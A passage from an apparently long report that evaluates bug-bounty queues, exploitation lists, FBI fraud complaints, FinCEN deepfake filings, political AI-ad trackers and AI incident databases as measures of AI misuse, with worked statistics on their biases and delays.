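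After the Mythos scan, Stenberg called the excitement about the model "primarily marketing". One heavily tested program is a poor basis for that conclusion, especially since earlier AI tools had already found the easier bugs in curl and prompted 200 to 300 fixes. An Anthropic researcher using OSS Scanner found the severe September flaw, which under the right conditions let a malicious server run code on the victim's machine. It was only the third flaw that curl had rated "high" since 2021. Anthropic does not officially say which model the scanner uses, so the find can't be attributed to a particular model.

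### Money, rules and duplicates

The number of vulnerability reports a project receives can change because the project changed its rules, which happened often in 2026. Stenberg's email of 12 February says reports to curl fell after the bounty ended, but the project moved from HackerOne to GitHub at the same time, so the drop could reflect either change. It moved back to HackerOne on 1 March. In July the maintainers took a month off and accepted no vulnerability reports, which would appear on a chart as a drop to zero.

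Other programs reacted to the volume in ways that also break their series:

- The Internet Bug Bounty, which had funded curl's rewards, stopped taking submissions in late March, and the file-sharing company Nextcloud suspended payments (heise's *Due to AI*).
- Google changed its rewards in May to favour real-world impact over volume (ThaiCERT's *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Strategy, Raises Android Rewards to $1.5 Million* (2026)).
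- GitHub split its program into a public and a private scheme in July (Hale (2026), *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*).
- Apple capped open reports in August, so its queue can no longer grow in line with supply (Ticong (2026), *Apple Caps Bug-Bounty Reports After AI Slop Flood*).
- HackerOne began to require proof of identity for bounty submissions between July and September.

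Bounties influence which flaws people look for. In *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO* (Zorz, 2026), the chief executive says payouts rose 26% in the first half of 2026 but routine findings will become harder to earn money from. In HackerOne's survey, 68% of researchers said AI had pushed them towards complex bugs with higher bounties. Some of the increase in severe findings may therefore reflect what researchers choose to work on.

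The definition of a valid report can also change. By November curl had raised its standard for a low-severity vulnerability, and 11% of the OSS Scanner findings met it. If the team had counted two of the 36 ordinary bugs as vulnerabilities, the share would have been 15.6%, the same as in spring. Automating triage could also change the valid share, even if the reports stayed the same. Elastic, whose program received more reports in the first half of 2026 than in 2024 and 2025 combined, built an AI triage agent that agreed with its engineers' decisions 85% of the time.

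Duplicate reports inflate the total when several researchers run similar tools on the same code, which Lee says is a particular problem for open-source projects. But duplicates are also informative, because an attacker could probably find a flaw that five people working independently found within a month. Analysts should count distinct flaws to measure discovery, and separately record how many people reported each one. Stenberg notes that researchers now feed every newly published fix to their models to look for similar mistakes, so the number of people reporting a flaw needs careful interpretation after a fix is announced.

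The US National Vulnerability Database, which adds severity scores and other details to CVE entries, fell far behind on this work in 2024. A sensor that counts only entries with a score from that database would show a drop in severe flaws when only the processing had slowed.

### How fast attackers exploit flaws

The best-known measure of speed is mean time to exploit, the average number of days between the release of a fix and the first known attack. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports that Google's threat researchers put it at 63 days in 2018 and minus one day in 2024. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) estimates minus seven days for 2025.

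The average can be negative because attackers exploit some flaws, known as zero-days, before a fix exists. The same flaw can also be exploited after the fix. In 2025, at least two groups exploited a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint as a zero-day, and three more exploited it after the patches came out. A measure based on the first attack misses the exploitation that followed the patches.

Zero-days can change the average time from fix to exploitation even when attackers get no faster. Suppose attackers exploit ten flaws each year. In the first year, they exploit two 60 days before the fix and eight 20 days after it. In the second year, they exploit four before the fix and six after it, with the same timing. The average falls from 4 days after the fix to 12 days before it if the analyst includes the zero-days, but stays at 20 days after the fix if the analyst excludes them.

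| Treatment of zero-days | Mean, first year | Mean, second year |
|---|---|---|
| Negative numbers | 4 days | −12 days |
| Zero | 16 days | 12 days |
| Left out | 20 days | 20 days |

Attackers took the same time to exploit a fixed flaw in both years, but the first row makes them look much faster in the later year, and the last row does not show that zero-days doubled. Reporting the share of flaws exploited before a fix separately from the median delay for the others would avoid both errors.

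Exploitation in recent years can also look faster than it was. Mandiant (2026), Google's incident-response business, bases the metrics in *M-Trends 2026* on its investigations of attacks during 2025. Those metrics would exclude a flaw published in December 2025 and first exploited the following April, but would include one exploited within days. Giving every flaw the same follow-up period, such as 30 days, removes this bias.

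Even taken at face value, the series says little about AI. Of the 70-day fall since 2018, 64 days had already happened by 2024, before the surge in AI-assisted discovery. The 2025 figure predates it too. Rapid7 (2026) found that confirmed exploitation of newly disclosed flaws with severity scores of 7 or more (out of 10) doubled in 2025, from 71 to 146, and that the median time from publication to a KEV listing fell. Those are annual figures for the same year. To find out whether attackers sped up after February 2026, an analyst could use the KEV list, which CISA updates throughout the year, to answer a question such as:

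> How many of every 1,000 high-severity flaws published in the CVE catalogue each month does CISA list as exploited within 30 days?

The analyst should watch the raw count as well as the rate, since a surge in published flaws would lower the rate. The KEV list gives the date a flaw was listed, not the date it was first attacked, so finding the zero-days requires vendors' announcements or incident reports. The list also does not record whether the attackers used AI.

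### What legitimate finds reveal about attackers

The main objection to using bounty data is that it records work by people trying to make software safer. A rise in reports could even mean less danger, because attackers can no longer use a flaw once a researcher has reported it and a developer has fixed it.

Wehner replies that finding flaws is the same skill whoever does it, so a model that helps defenders probably helps attackers as well. Stenberg makes the same point about curl, where criminals could run the tools researchers use and exploit the flaws they find before the project has time to fix them. The growing backlog makes this more serious, because a valid report lowers the risk only once someone has acted on it.

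But finding a flaw is only part of an attack. Wehner points out that defenders' tools often work within a narrow scope and without anyone trying to stop them. Many of curl's AI-found flaws depend on combinations of options that nobody is likely to use. Even the severe one required an upload of about the right size to a malicious server and a particular arrangement of memory. Stenberg thinks an attempt to exploit it would most likely cause a crash.

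A rise in valid reports is therefore good evidence that more people can find flaws, but it only weakly suggests that more people are being attacked. It is most useful as an early reason to check more closely whether attackers are exploiting flaws.

### Scoring queues, catalogue and exploitation lists

The scores again rate each stream as a measure of AI misuse.

| Sensor | Latency | Noise | Access | Manipulability |
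|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private queue: valid reports a month on one platform | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| CVE catalogue: new entries a month | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| KEV list: severe flaws exploited within 30 days of publication | 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 |

All three get 0 for noise because none of them separates AI-assisted attacks from other activity. The KEV list would score higher as a measure of exploitation by any method, since CISA requires evidence of an attack before it adds a flaw.

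The platform's staff can check their queue daily, but outsiders get only selected totals, usually weeks later. curl is an exception because, since 26 October 2026, it has handled low- and medium-severity flaws on a public tracker, where anyone can read the claims and verdicts before the CVE entries appear. The tracker would score 3 for access and latency, but it covers only one project.

Inflating the number of valid reports is hard, because adding 10% to HackerOne's March figure would have taken about 1,170 genuine flaws, four times XBOW's total. The catalogue is easier to inflate with minor flaws, because many organisations, including curl, can issue their own identifiers. Exploitation counts are small enough for one group to affect. Rapid7's 146 flaws amount to about 12 a month, so a group caught exploiting two more would raise that month's total by about a sixth. Attackers who hide their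 intrusions well can lower the count without extra effort.

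## Reading fraud complaints and bank reports

Fraud complaints and bank reports record money people have lost, so they measure harm more directly than malware samples or bug reports do. They are weaker evidence about the criminal's tools, because a victim sees only the messages and calls, and a bank may see only the payment.

### The FBI's first AI count

Americans can report online crime to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), which refers cases to investigators and publishes yearly statistics. In the *2025 IC3 Annual Report*, 22,364 of 1,008,597 complaints (2.2%) carry the label "AI Related". These complaints account for $893 million of the $20.9 billion in reported losses (4.3%).

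| Crime | Complaints with the AI label | Share of that crime's complaints | Losses with the AI label | Share of that crime's losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 4,356 | 6.0% | $632.0 million | 7.3% |
| Extortion | 1,764 | 2.0% | $2.9 million | 2.4% |
| Phishing and spoofing | 803 | 0.4% | $10.3 million | 4.8% |
| Employment fraud | 691 | 2.8% | $12.6 million | 3.5% |
| Romance and confidence fraud | 626 | 2.7% | $19.0 million | 2.0% |
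| Fake technical support | 574 | 1.2% | $19.5 million | 0.9% |
| Business email compromise (BEC) | 135 | 0.5% | $30.3 million | 1.0% |

Investment fraud makes up 71% of the losses with the label but only 19% of the complaints. Total losses would therefore mostly track investment fraud, while the number of complaints would mostly track other crimes.

The breakdown also leaves out 8,868 AI-related complaints (40%), which account for about $95 million. The FBI's full list of crime types adds up to only 13,496 AI-related complaints. Among complaints of all kinds, the gap is 24%. The gap in AI-related complaints is odd because the FBI's definitions allow the AI label only after someone has selected a crime type.

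In the smaller categories, a few large claims can dominate the total losses. 63 complaints about counterfeits and stolen intellectual property had the AI label, but they accounted for 38% of all losses in that category.

### What the label records

The FBI applies the label when the "information reported contains a reference to artificial intelligence". IC3 analysts review complaints "as appropriate" and add such descriptions for tracking. In practice the label works much like a keyword, because it depends on what the victim noticed, suspected and wrote down.

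The FBI's count of AI-related complaints leaves out every victim who chatted with a language model and thought it was a person. It includes people who only suspected AI, perhaps because a caller's voice sounded odd. Under the FBI's wording, it would also include someone who put money into a fake "AI trading" scheme, even if the criminals used no AI.

Business email compromise (BEC) gives a rough idea of how often victims fail to notice the use of AI. Hao and colleagues estimated that AI had generated at least 14% of the BEC emails Barracuda detected in April 2025, about 25 times the 0.5% of BEC complaints that carried the AI label. The two figures have different denominators, since most emails never lead to a complaint. But we would expect a gap this large if businesses rarely realise that a model wrote the email that fooled them.

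Complainants aged 60 or over were also less likely to mention AI (1.6%) than those aged 17 or younger (2.7%). Older victims may have encountered less AI or been less likely to recognise it, and the label doesn't show which.

### What the investment fraud figure implies

AI-related investment losses were $632 million, against a total of more than $8 billion. This gap could exist because many victims do not realise how far AI may be involved, or because criminals used AI in few of these scams and victims noticed it every time. The FBI argues that the gap demonstrates the first explanation, which may well be true, but the gap is consistent with both.

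SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) calls the $893 million "a floor, not a ceiling", but it would be a floor only if every mention of AI were correct. The article also describes some BEC losses as having a "confirmed AI component", although the FBI report describes the label as a reference to AI and doesn't mention confirmation.

Correcting for an imperfect detector, in this case the victim, shows how little we can learn from the label alone. Nobody has published victims' true and false positive rates, so the rates below are invented.

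| Victims who mention AI when criminals used it | Victims who mention AI when criminals did not | Implied share of investment complaints involving AI |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | 10% |
| 10% | 1% | 56% |
| 10% | 5% | 20% |
| 10% | 6% | 0% |

All four rows fit the observed 6%. To narrow the range, investigators could ask a random sample of complainants for their saved messages and recordings, then compare these with records seized from scam centres. This would show how often criminals used AI, but not how much less victims would have lost without it. The average investment loss is about $145,000 in complaints with the AI label and $117,000 in the rest, but people who lose more may write longer complaints, which are more likely to mention AI.

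The Consumer Federation of America's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) estimates the true cost of AI-enabled fraud at $6.3 billion. That is about seven times the FBI's figure, and the group's estimate for all online crime is also about seven times the FBI's total. The AI fraud estimate appears to account for victims who never complained, but not for those who complained without realizing that AI was involved. The group also writes that AI-enabled fraud "added another" $6.3 billion, although the FBI's total already includes the losses it labels as AI-related.

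### Daily complaints, yearly figures

IC3 receives almost 3,000 complaints a day, and the FBI can act on some of them quickly. According to an FBI leaflet, IC3 can alert banks to a fraudulent payment so that they freeze the money. The statistics take far longer to come out. The first full count of complaints involving AI appeared in April 2026, in an annual report that gave no monthly figures.

The FBI released a partial count sooner, announcing on 8 December 2025 that AI had featured in more than 9,000 complaints from January to July. The Treasury Department's *2026 National Money Laundering Risk Assessment* (2026) repeats this figure. Subtracting it from the annual total leaves up to about 13,400 complaints for August to December, which would mean that the monthly average roughly doubled, from about 1,300 to 2,700.

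That could be an important warning, but only if both counts used the same rule. IC3's analysts may have labelled some of the earlier complaints after the first count. The first count may also have left out complaints with no crime type. If so, the comparable annual figure would be 13,496, and the monthly average would have fallen to about 900. Without a published definition for the December figure, an analyst cannot tell whether AI-related complaints doubled or declined.

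A weekly series would solve much of this problem. It could start from a narrower question than the current label:

> How many of every 1,000 complaints filed with IC3 each week report a loss and describe a cloned voice, a faked video or a suspected chatbot?

The work looks manageable. IC3 receives about 19,400 complaints a week, so reading all of them at two minutes each would take 16 full-time staff. If a program searched for key terms first, then at last year's rate about 430 complaints a week would need a closer look. One person working full-time could review those at five minutes each. A second person could read a random sample of the rest to find descriptions the search had missed.

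Privacy would limit how detailed the published counts could be. There were fewer than three complaints a week about AI-related business email compromise (BEC) in 2025, so a weekly table by state and crime could identify a company. National totals that combine the rarer crimes would avoid most of that risk.

The definition would be the hardest part to maintain. New terms for AI will come into use, and adding them to the search list could produce an artificial rise. Analysts would have to run the old and new lists side by side for a few months. They would also have to revise the counts and losses for recent weeks, because the FBI notes that a complaint's crime type and loss can change as an investigation proceeds. With about 430 cases a week, two consecutive weeks could easily differ by 13% by chance, even if the underlying rate stayed the same.

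### Consumer Sentinel and the UK service

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, runs a larger complaint database called Consumer Sentinel. AARP's *New FBI Report* explains that Consumer Sentinel's data overlaps with the FBI's but covers consumer scams more broadly, including offline ones. People filed about 3 million complaints in 2025 and reported $15.9 billion in fraud losses, up from $12.5 billion in 2024.

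Comparing the two agencies' totals is more useful than adding them, which would count some victims twice. Losses reported to the FTC rose by 27% and those reported to the FBI rose by 26%, so the increase is unlikely to come from a quirk of one agency's form. But the increases don't show whether AI contributed, and wider publicity about scams could have raised both totals.

In the UK, fraud victims in England, Wales and Northern Ireland report to Report Fraud, a national service run by the City of London Police, while those in Scotland report to Police Scotland. Report Fraud replaced Action Fraud at the end of 2025. A new form and a new publicity campaign can change who reports and what they write, so comparisons across that date need care. One advantage of the UK is that the Crime Survey for England and Wales estimates fraud from a sample of the public, including fraud that victims didn't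 report. If complaints rose while the survey's estimate stayed flat, the rise would more likely come from increased reporting than from more fraud.

### The deepfake label in bank reports

US banks, money transmitters, casinos and similar businesses must file a suspicious activity report with the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) when they suspect that a transaction involves crime. According to its *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), FinCEN received 4.8 million reports that year.

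In November 2024, FinCEN issued an alert about deepfakes, which are images, video, audio or documents made or altered with AI. It had seen more reports of suspected deepfakes since 2023, often involving forged identity documents that criminals used to get past a bank's checks. It asked banks to write "FIN-2024-DEEPFAKEFRAUD" in a notes field and in the narrative when they report a deepfake. Because this was a request, a bank can report a deepfake in full without including the term.

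Banks also use the term when they only suspect a deepfake. NASCUS's *FinCEN Alert on Fraud Schemes Involving Deepfake Media Targeting Financial Institutions* lists some of the warning signs, including detection software flagging a customer's photo. Others, such as a new account with many rapid payments, are just as common in fraud without AI. A bank that buys a more sensitive detector would probably file more reports with the term, even if the number of forgeries stayed the same.

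A bank normally has 30 days to file a report after it first detects grounds for one, or 60 if it cannot identify a suspect. If a criminal opens an account with a forged licence in January and the bank notices in May, the report may not arrive until July.

There is still little public data on how often banks use the term. FinCEN's annual review lists the alert but not the number of reports that used the term. The Treasury Department's risk assessment describes criminals who laundered money through accounts opened with identities they had apparently made with AI, but it also gives no count. The term is still in use, since FinCEN's *Dating or Defrauding* (2026) directs banks to the alert for filing instructions. Any of the 464 government agencies with access to FinCEN's search tool could presumably search for the term and count the reports in minutes.

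An older label shows what such a count might look like. In a September 2023 alert, FinCEN asked banks to use a similar term for "pig butchering", in which criminals befriend someone online and then steer them into fake cryptocurrency investments. Three years later, FinCEN published an analysis of 33,904 reports on these scams, filed from the day of the alert through the end of 2025 and covering about $12.7 billion. The newest reports were eight months old when the analysis was published.

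The ABA Banking Journal notes that the number of reports grew by an average of 10.9% a month. Compounded over 27 months, that would be a 16-fold increase, but an average of monthly changes can exaggerate growth. If reports go from 100 to 150 and back to 100, the average monthly change is about 8%, even though the number of reports is back where it started. The series also starts when banks first learned of the label, so part of the early growth probably came from banks starting to use it.

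Bank reports also evidently miss many cases. SecureWorld gives 61,559 FBI complaints about cryptocurrency investment fraud for 2025 alone, nearly twice the number of bank reports for 28 months, though one bank report can cover several victims. According to The Record, banks often notice these scams when a customer sends money to a cryptocurrency firm or wires it to a suspicious recipient. A bank can't tell from either payment whether the "friend" was a chatbot. The deepfake label is therefore most useful for forged documents and faces that a bank examines itself, while complaints are a better place to look for cloned voices and fake companions.

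Even the total number of bank reports is hard to interpret. FinCEN's figures imply growth of about 2% in fiscal 2025, while Thomson Reuters gives a lower total for 2025 but growth of almost 8%. Thomson Reuters also warns that AI agents could soon produce a surge of low-value filings, in which case a rise in reports might reflect greater use of AI by banks rather than by criminals.

### How many victims never report

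The FTC estimates that Americans may have lost as much as $195.9 billion to fraud in 2024, about 15 times the $12.7 billion they reported. For people aged 60 and over, who reported losing $2.4 billion, Fox Business' *Older Americans lost up to $81.5B in the past year* gives the agency's estimate as $10.1 billion to $81.5 billion, depending on the method.

Because victims report so little of what they lose, a small change in the reported share can look like a large rise in fraud. If true losses had stayed at $195.9 billion, a rise in the reported share from 6.4% to 8.1% would account for the entire 2025 increase in losses reported to the FTC. FBI agent Keith Custer told the Baltimore television station WMAR that "some" of the doubling in reported losses over three years "may be new reporting".

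Other evidence suggests that the increase is at least partly real. PYMNTS's *Consumer Fraud Losses Quintupled Since 2020, FTC Says* reports testimony that the growth since 2020 comes largely from more people reporting losses of $100,000 or more. A publicity campaign would probably have brought in many reports of small losses too. However, people with large losses may have become more willing to report them, and totals that depend on a few very large losses are volatile. An AI sensor should therefore track the number of victims and the median loss as well as the total.

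Fraud figures for a single age group can be misleading. Phishing complaints to the FBI from people aged 60 and over more than doubled, from 23,252 in 2024 to 48,064 in 2025. Across all ages, complaints fell slightly in 2025, from a 2024 total that TechRepublic's *FBI Flags Rising Holiday Scams Spreading Across Email, Social, and Web* puts at more than 193,000. Criminals may have targeted older people more, or more complainants may have filled in the optional age field.

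### Late discovery, publicity and false complaints

In investment scams, victims often see fake profits for months and discover the fraud only when they try to withdraw their money. In 2025 an FBI operation contacted 3,780 victims of cryptocurrency investment fraud, and SecureWorld reports that 78% did not know they were being scammed. If a scam begins in March and the victim complains in October, the complaint will count toward October and appear in the annual report the following April, 13 months after the first message. By then the criminals may have changed models several times. Analysts should record the dates of first contact and last payment, and group cases by date of first contact when they want to know what a new model changed. Counts for recent months will then be too low until the remaining victims come forward, so they will need a statistical correction.

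Publicity can change what victims write as well as whether they report. The FBI issued warnings about AI-generated video in investment clubs in July 2025, deepfake scams in September and altered "proof of life" images in December. Someone who had read one of these might describe a strange phone call as a voice clone when a year earlier they would have called it a bad line. The first AI count made national news in April 2026, so the 2026 figure would probably rise even if criminals' use of AI stayed the same. Publicity would affect answers to questions about observable facts less than it affects use of the word "AI". For example, the form could ask whether the caller sounded like a relative, or whether the victim ever met the person on a live video call.

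Mass false complaints are a separate problem from publicity, which changes honest reports. Raising the 2025 AI count by a tenth would take about 2,240 complaints, which a language model could write in a few hours. They would need different names, payment details and stories to survive review, and the FBI removes duplicate losses as far as it can. A campaign could still work if analysts counted the complaints before anyone investigated them. Requiring a payment that a bank can confirm would make false complaints much harder to pass off as real, but it would exclude victims who lost no money, including many extortion victims.

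### Scoring complaints and bank reports

The grades use the same 0-to-3 scale as before. The first row is for an outside analyst. The other two are for a government agency with permission to search the records, since most people can't access them.

| Sensor | Latency | Noise | Access | Manipulability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public complaint statistics: the FBI's yearly AI count | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
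| Internal complaint records: complaints a week that describe AI | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Bank reports: reports a month with the deepfake term | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The internal records get 2 for latency. Staff could count a complaint within days of receiving it, but many victims take weeks or longer to complain. The records would get 1 for long-running investment scams. Bank reports get 1 because the filing deadline can add two months to the time the bank took to notice.

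All three get 0 for noise because nobody has published error rates for the labels, measured how coverage varies or ruled out changes in collection. The internal complaint records would be the easiest to improve, because the FBI could contact a sample of complainants and check their evidence, which outsiders can't do with published totals.

Bank reports are the hardest to fake in bulk, because a criminal would have to fool many compliance departments into filing them. The count is easier to distort by accident, since one large bank could raise it by adding the deepfake term to its standard template or lower it by dropping the term.

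## Reading disinformation collections and AI incident databases

Disinformation collections and AI incident databases are good for finding cases but much less reliable for counting them, because people select what goes into them. Fraud victims usually have a loss to report, but disinformation (false or misleading content spread on purpose) seldom causes one. Records of it therefore begin when a fact-checker, platform or researcher decides that a post or video deserves attention. AI incident databases are filtered further because they rely mostly on what journalists choose to cover.

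### Three kinds of disinformation record

| Record | Who selects the cases | Evidence of AI use | Updates | What researchers can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checkers' databases | Journalists, who pick doubtful claims that are spreading | Detection tools, watermarks, visual errors, original footage | Daily | The published articles |
| Platforms' reports of removed networks | The platform's own investigators | The investigators' findings, often without the underlying evidence | Every few months, or irregularly | Summaries and a few examples |
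| Collections of political deepfakes | Academics and journalists | Labels, news reports, trained coders' judgement | Every few weeks or months | The videos, and sometimes the coding |

Fact-checkers can have strong evidence that a single image was made or edited with AI. In June 2026 the governor of Texas posted a picture of what looked like a female version of James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate. PolitiFact reports that a check with Google's Gemini showed that Google AI had edited or generated most or all of the picture. Google's tools put an invisible watermark in the images they make, so this check can identify images from Google's models but can't rule out that an image came from another company's model.

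The number of fact-checks is a poor measure of the number of fakes because it depends on how many claims staff can check. A newsroom that can check 100 claims a month will publish about 100 whether there are 1,000 fakes in circulation or 10,000. The share it judges to be AI-made can change, but that may be because it chose different claims to check. Funding also affects the number of fact-checks. Meta used to pay fact-checkers to review posts on its platforms, but ended the US part of that programme in 2025.

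Platforms remove networks mainly for how they behave, such as running fake accounts that pose as unrelated people. Investigators don't need to show that anyone used AI, so a report may not mention it even if the network used it daily. Outsiders can rarely check whether a network used AI, and access to data has become worse in some respects. Around the time of its sale in 2022, Twitter stopped releasing posts from the state-backed accounts it removed. Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for following public posts, in August 2024, and its replacement is open only to approved researchers. However, since October 2025, EU rules have let vetted researchers request non-public data from the largest platforms. AI companies' own reports on influence operations are more useful for tracing a campaign to a model.

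### AI use, deception and effect in the 2026 midterms

The Wesleyan Media Project, a research group that tracks US political advertising, keeps one of the better-documented collections of political AI content. *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that by 11 October the group had found 220 campaign videos made at least partly with AI, and that more than 70% of them did not disclose this. The group had detected less than $50,000 of spending on such ads for 2024.

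| Release in 2026 | Ads found | Spending on them | Ads without an AI disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | 33 | About $20 million | 52% |
| September | 164 | Just under $80 million | 69% |
| October | 220 | Over $137 million | Over 70% |

Campaigns clearly used much more AI than in 2024, but the rise during 2026 is partly due to a wider search. For its May release, *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion*, the Wesleyan Media Project followed news reports, searched for ads with AI disclaimers and watched for deepfakes. By September, it was also looking for other AI visuals, according to its *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026). The group describes its totals as an undercount because it is often hard to know whether an ad used AI.

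The wider search could also explain some of the apparent fall in disclosure. Ads with a disclaimer are the easiest to find, so they were probably over-represented in May. As coders found more unlabelled ads, the undisclosed share would have risen even if campaigns had disclosed AI use at a constant rate.

The total spent on AI ads should also be compared with overall ad spending. Wesleyan Media Project's *GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows* (2026) puts ad spending in Senate races alone at $463 million in the two weeks to 11 October, more than three times the total for AI ads in all races up to that date. The AI total also includes the full cost of airing each ad, even if only a few seconds of it were made with AI.

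An undisclosed ad isn't necessarily deceptive or illegal. More than 30 states have laws on AI in political advertising, according to *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026), but the rules differ. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* explains that campaigns in California must label an AI video only if they mean to harm a candidate or deceive voters. The disclosure rate therefore depends partly on where the closest races are.

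The videos range from harmless to plainly false. Some campaigns used AI instead of stock footage, for example to show a handshake. A Republican group made a fake Talarico read out old social media posts, which Axios' *An explosion of AI deepfakes is redefining American elections* (2026) notes were real. An ad for his opponent, Ken Paxton, gave Talarico an invented monologue on God and gender. Some fakes are unlikely to fool anyone, such as an unlabelled video from Senator John Cornyn that showed a rival as a "show dog" (Texas Tribune, 2026). All of these could count as AI use but only some as deception, and the total does not separate them.

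The collection contains no evidence about what voters believed, so it can't show whether the ads influenced them. Travis Ridout, who co-directs the Wesleyan project, told Rogelberg that false claims in an ad may influence voters even when they recognise it as AI, which is plausible. Less than two weeks before the vote, Dale Leal (2026), in *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign*, described the electoral and social impact as "yet to be seen". To measure the effect on beliefs, researchers could show an ad to one randomly chosen group and a version without the AI footage to another, then ask both groups what they believe about the candidate.

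A sensor for deception could start from a narrower question:

> Of every 1,000 ads aired in US federal races each month, how many show a real person saying or doing something they didn't, without a label viewers would notice?

This question would not cover the Texas governor's picture because it was a post, not a paid ad. A separate count of posts would need its own measure of exposure, such as views.

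### How news becomes a count

The AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor both compile lists of incidents from news coverage. At the AI Incident Database, people submit articles and editors search for more. An editor decides whether each article describes a new incident or belongs with an existing one. In October 2025 the database held about 1,200 incidents and 5,300 reports. The OECD's monitor is largely automated. Software groups news articles into events, and an AI model summarizes each event and explains why it counts as an incident or a hazard (a potential harm).

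Neither method produces a standard unit. The AI Incident Database counts three Russian disinformation campaigns aimed at Germany's 2025 election as one incident. Another incident, dated 1 January 2020, covers what the database's *Consumers* describes as a global ecosystem of investment fraud. The theft of about $1,080 from an Indian play school owner, by someone who allegedly cloned a voice, also counts as one incident.

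The number of new entries in the AI Incident Database depends heavily on its editors' work. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, lists 108 incidents added between November 2025 and January 2026. More than 40 of them are dated before November, and one dates from February 2020. The database's next roundup mentions concentrated searches of Balkan news and fact-checking sites for cases that editors had missed. The database added 148 incidents from May to July, 37% more than from November to January, but a count of additions cannot show how much of that increase came from new harm.

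### A spam study and a blog post

The OECD's monitor lists the Barracuda, Columbia and Chicago study of AI-written spam as an AI incident, although the study measured AI use in a large collection of emails and reported no particular attack. The OECD's summary, *AI Now Generates Majority of Global Spam and Malicious Emails*, argues that AI-written spam is harder to detect and therefore harms people and communities. It also applies the study's spam figure to malicious emails in general, as Greenberg's article did.

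Other entries show the same problem. OECD's *AI-Driven Scams Surge with Deepfakes and Realistic Impersonations in 2026* (2026) summarises experts' warnings about the coming year. OECD's *Global Surge in AI-Driven Fraud and Deepfake Scams* (2026) includes the FBI's annual total of $893 million, so this single entry covers more than 22,000 complaints. OECD's *AI-Generated Deepfake Investment Scams Defraud Victims in Turkey* (2026) describes one criminal group and four arrests. Counting entries would give all three equal weight. A usable sensor would have to keep only entries that describe a specific event with a date and an identifiable target.

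The second distortion began with the AI Incident Database's roundup of 2 February 2026, a blog post by Atherton. Under the heading "Deepfake-enabled fraud is now a default business model", Atherton wrote that impersonation for profit was the largest theme among the new entries. Four days later, the Guardian ran the headline "Deepfake fraud taking place on an industrial scale, study finds". Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* that the "study" was Atherton's blog post. TechCentral.ie's *Deepfake fraud is increasingly widespread, according to study* (2026) also called it a study on 9 February.

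The numbers also changed as they were cited. Nawrocki (2026) wrote in *Staying on Guard Against the Growing Use of Deepfakes* that the database had documented "more than a hundred separate deepfake incidents" in those three months. That figure appears to be the total of 108 incidents of all kinds, including a Waymo car that ran over a cat and a Canadian tax chatbot that gave wrong answers. Fewer than 40 of the 108 titles use the word "deepfake", although a broader definition would add some cloned voices and fake images.

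Percentages based on the database can mislead in the same way. Compare the Cloud's *81% of AI Fraud Cases in 2025 Relied on Deepfakes* presents a share of database entries as a share of all AI fraud. A fake video of Elon Musk makes a better news story than a chatbot that writes ordinary scam messages, so deepfakes would dominate the entries even if most AI fraud involved only text.

### Testing incident data on self-driving cars

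Abraham and colleagues tested whether statistical methods could correct for these problems. One of them, Sean McGregor, created the AI Incident Database, so the criticism comes partly from the database's own side. They borrowed the idea of phases from epidemic surveillance and defined six for a type of AI harm:

1. No evidence that it has occurred
2. Rare
3. Expanding rapidly, without effective controls
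4. Endemic (persistently common) and unmitigated
5. Endemic but mitigated
6. Rare because controls work

The method adjusts recent counts for late reports, divides them by a measure of exposure where one exists, and adjusts for media attention if necessary. It then looks for lasting changes in the result and assigns each month to a phase. Self-driving cars make a good test because California requires companies to report every collision within ten days and to disclose how far their test cars drive.

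Researchers found 75 self-driving car incidents in the AI Incident Database, based on 565 news reports, from July 2014 to February 2025. The average delay between an incident and its report was 170 days, but the median in their fitted model was only about 17 days, so a minority of cases that emerged very late raised the average. A monthly count could therefore look nearly complete within weeks and still change months later.

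They then compared the news-based incidents with California's reports from January 2019 onward. The database had zero to four incidents a month, while the state had up to 22 collisions. The correlation between the two series was 0.12, where 1 would mean they rose and fell perfectly together. Shifting one series by up to six months to allow for slow reporting raised the correlation only to 0.20, which was not statistically significant.

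The phases barely matched either. The two sources gave the same phase in 15.3% of months, when chance alone would have produced 9.7%. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, shows how much of the possible improvement over chance the sources achieved:

**kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062**

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so the news-based phases matched the phases in the official data about as often as they would by chance.

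The comparison was somewhat harsh. The database had no incidents in 54% of the months, and the method automatically put those months in the first phase. California had at least one collision every month, so the two sources could not agree in those months. They agreed in about a third of the remaining 39 months, which is better but still poor. The database also includes other states and Teslas under human supervision, while California's reports on autonomous vehicles cover neither. The paper gives the overlap as 85 months, but its stated dates span only 74, so the exact kappa is less reliable than the general result.

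News-based incident data can show risk rising when it is actually falling. In October 2023 the robotaxi company Cruise suspended its cars after one of them dragged a pedestrian, and its collisions in California's data fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. The risk measured from news reports rose after the suspension because coverage had surged, so an automatic alarm based on those reports could have gone off just as the danger fell.

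### Deepfakes without a known exposure

Deepfakes have no equivalent of miles driven for cars. The researchers had 296 incidents, based on 1,114 reports, from March 2017 to September 2025, and needed to estimate how widely people could make deepfakes. They used GitHub, a site where programmers share code and can "star" projects they like. They added up the stars for eight face-swapping and voice-cloning projects, halving the weight of each star every 24 months because old tools fall out of use. They also used Google searches for "deepfake" as a measure of media attention.

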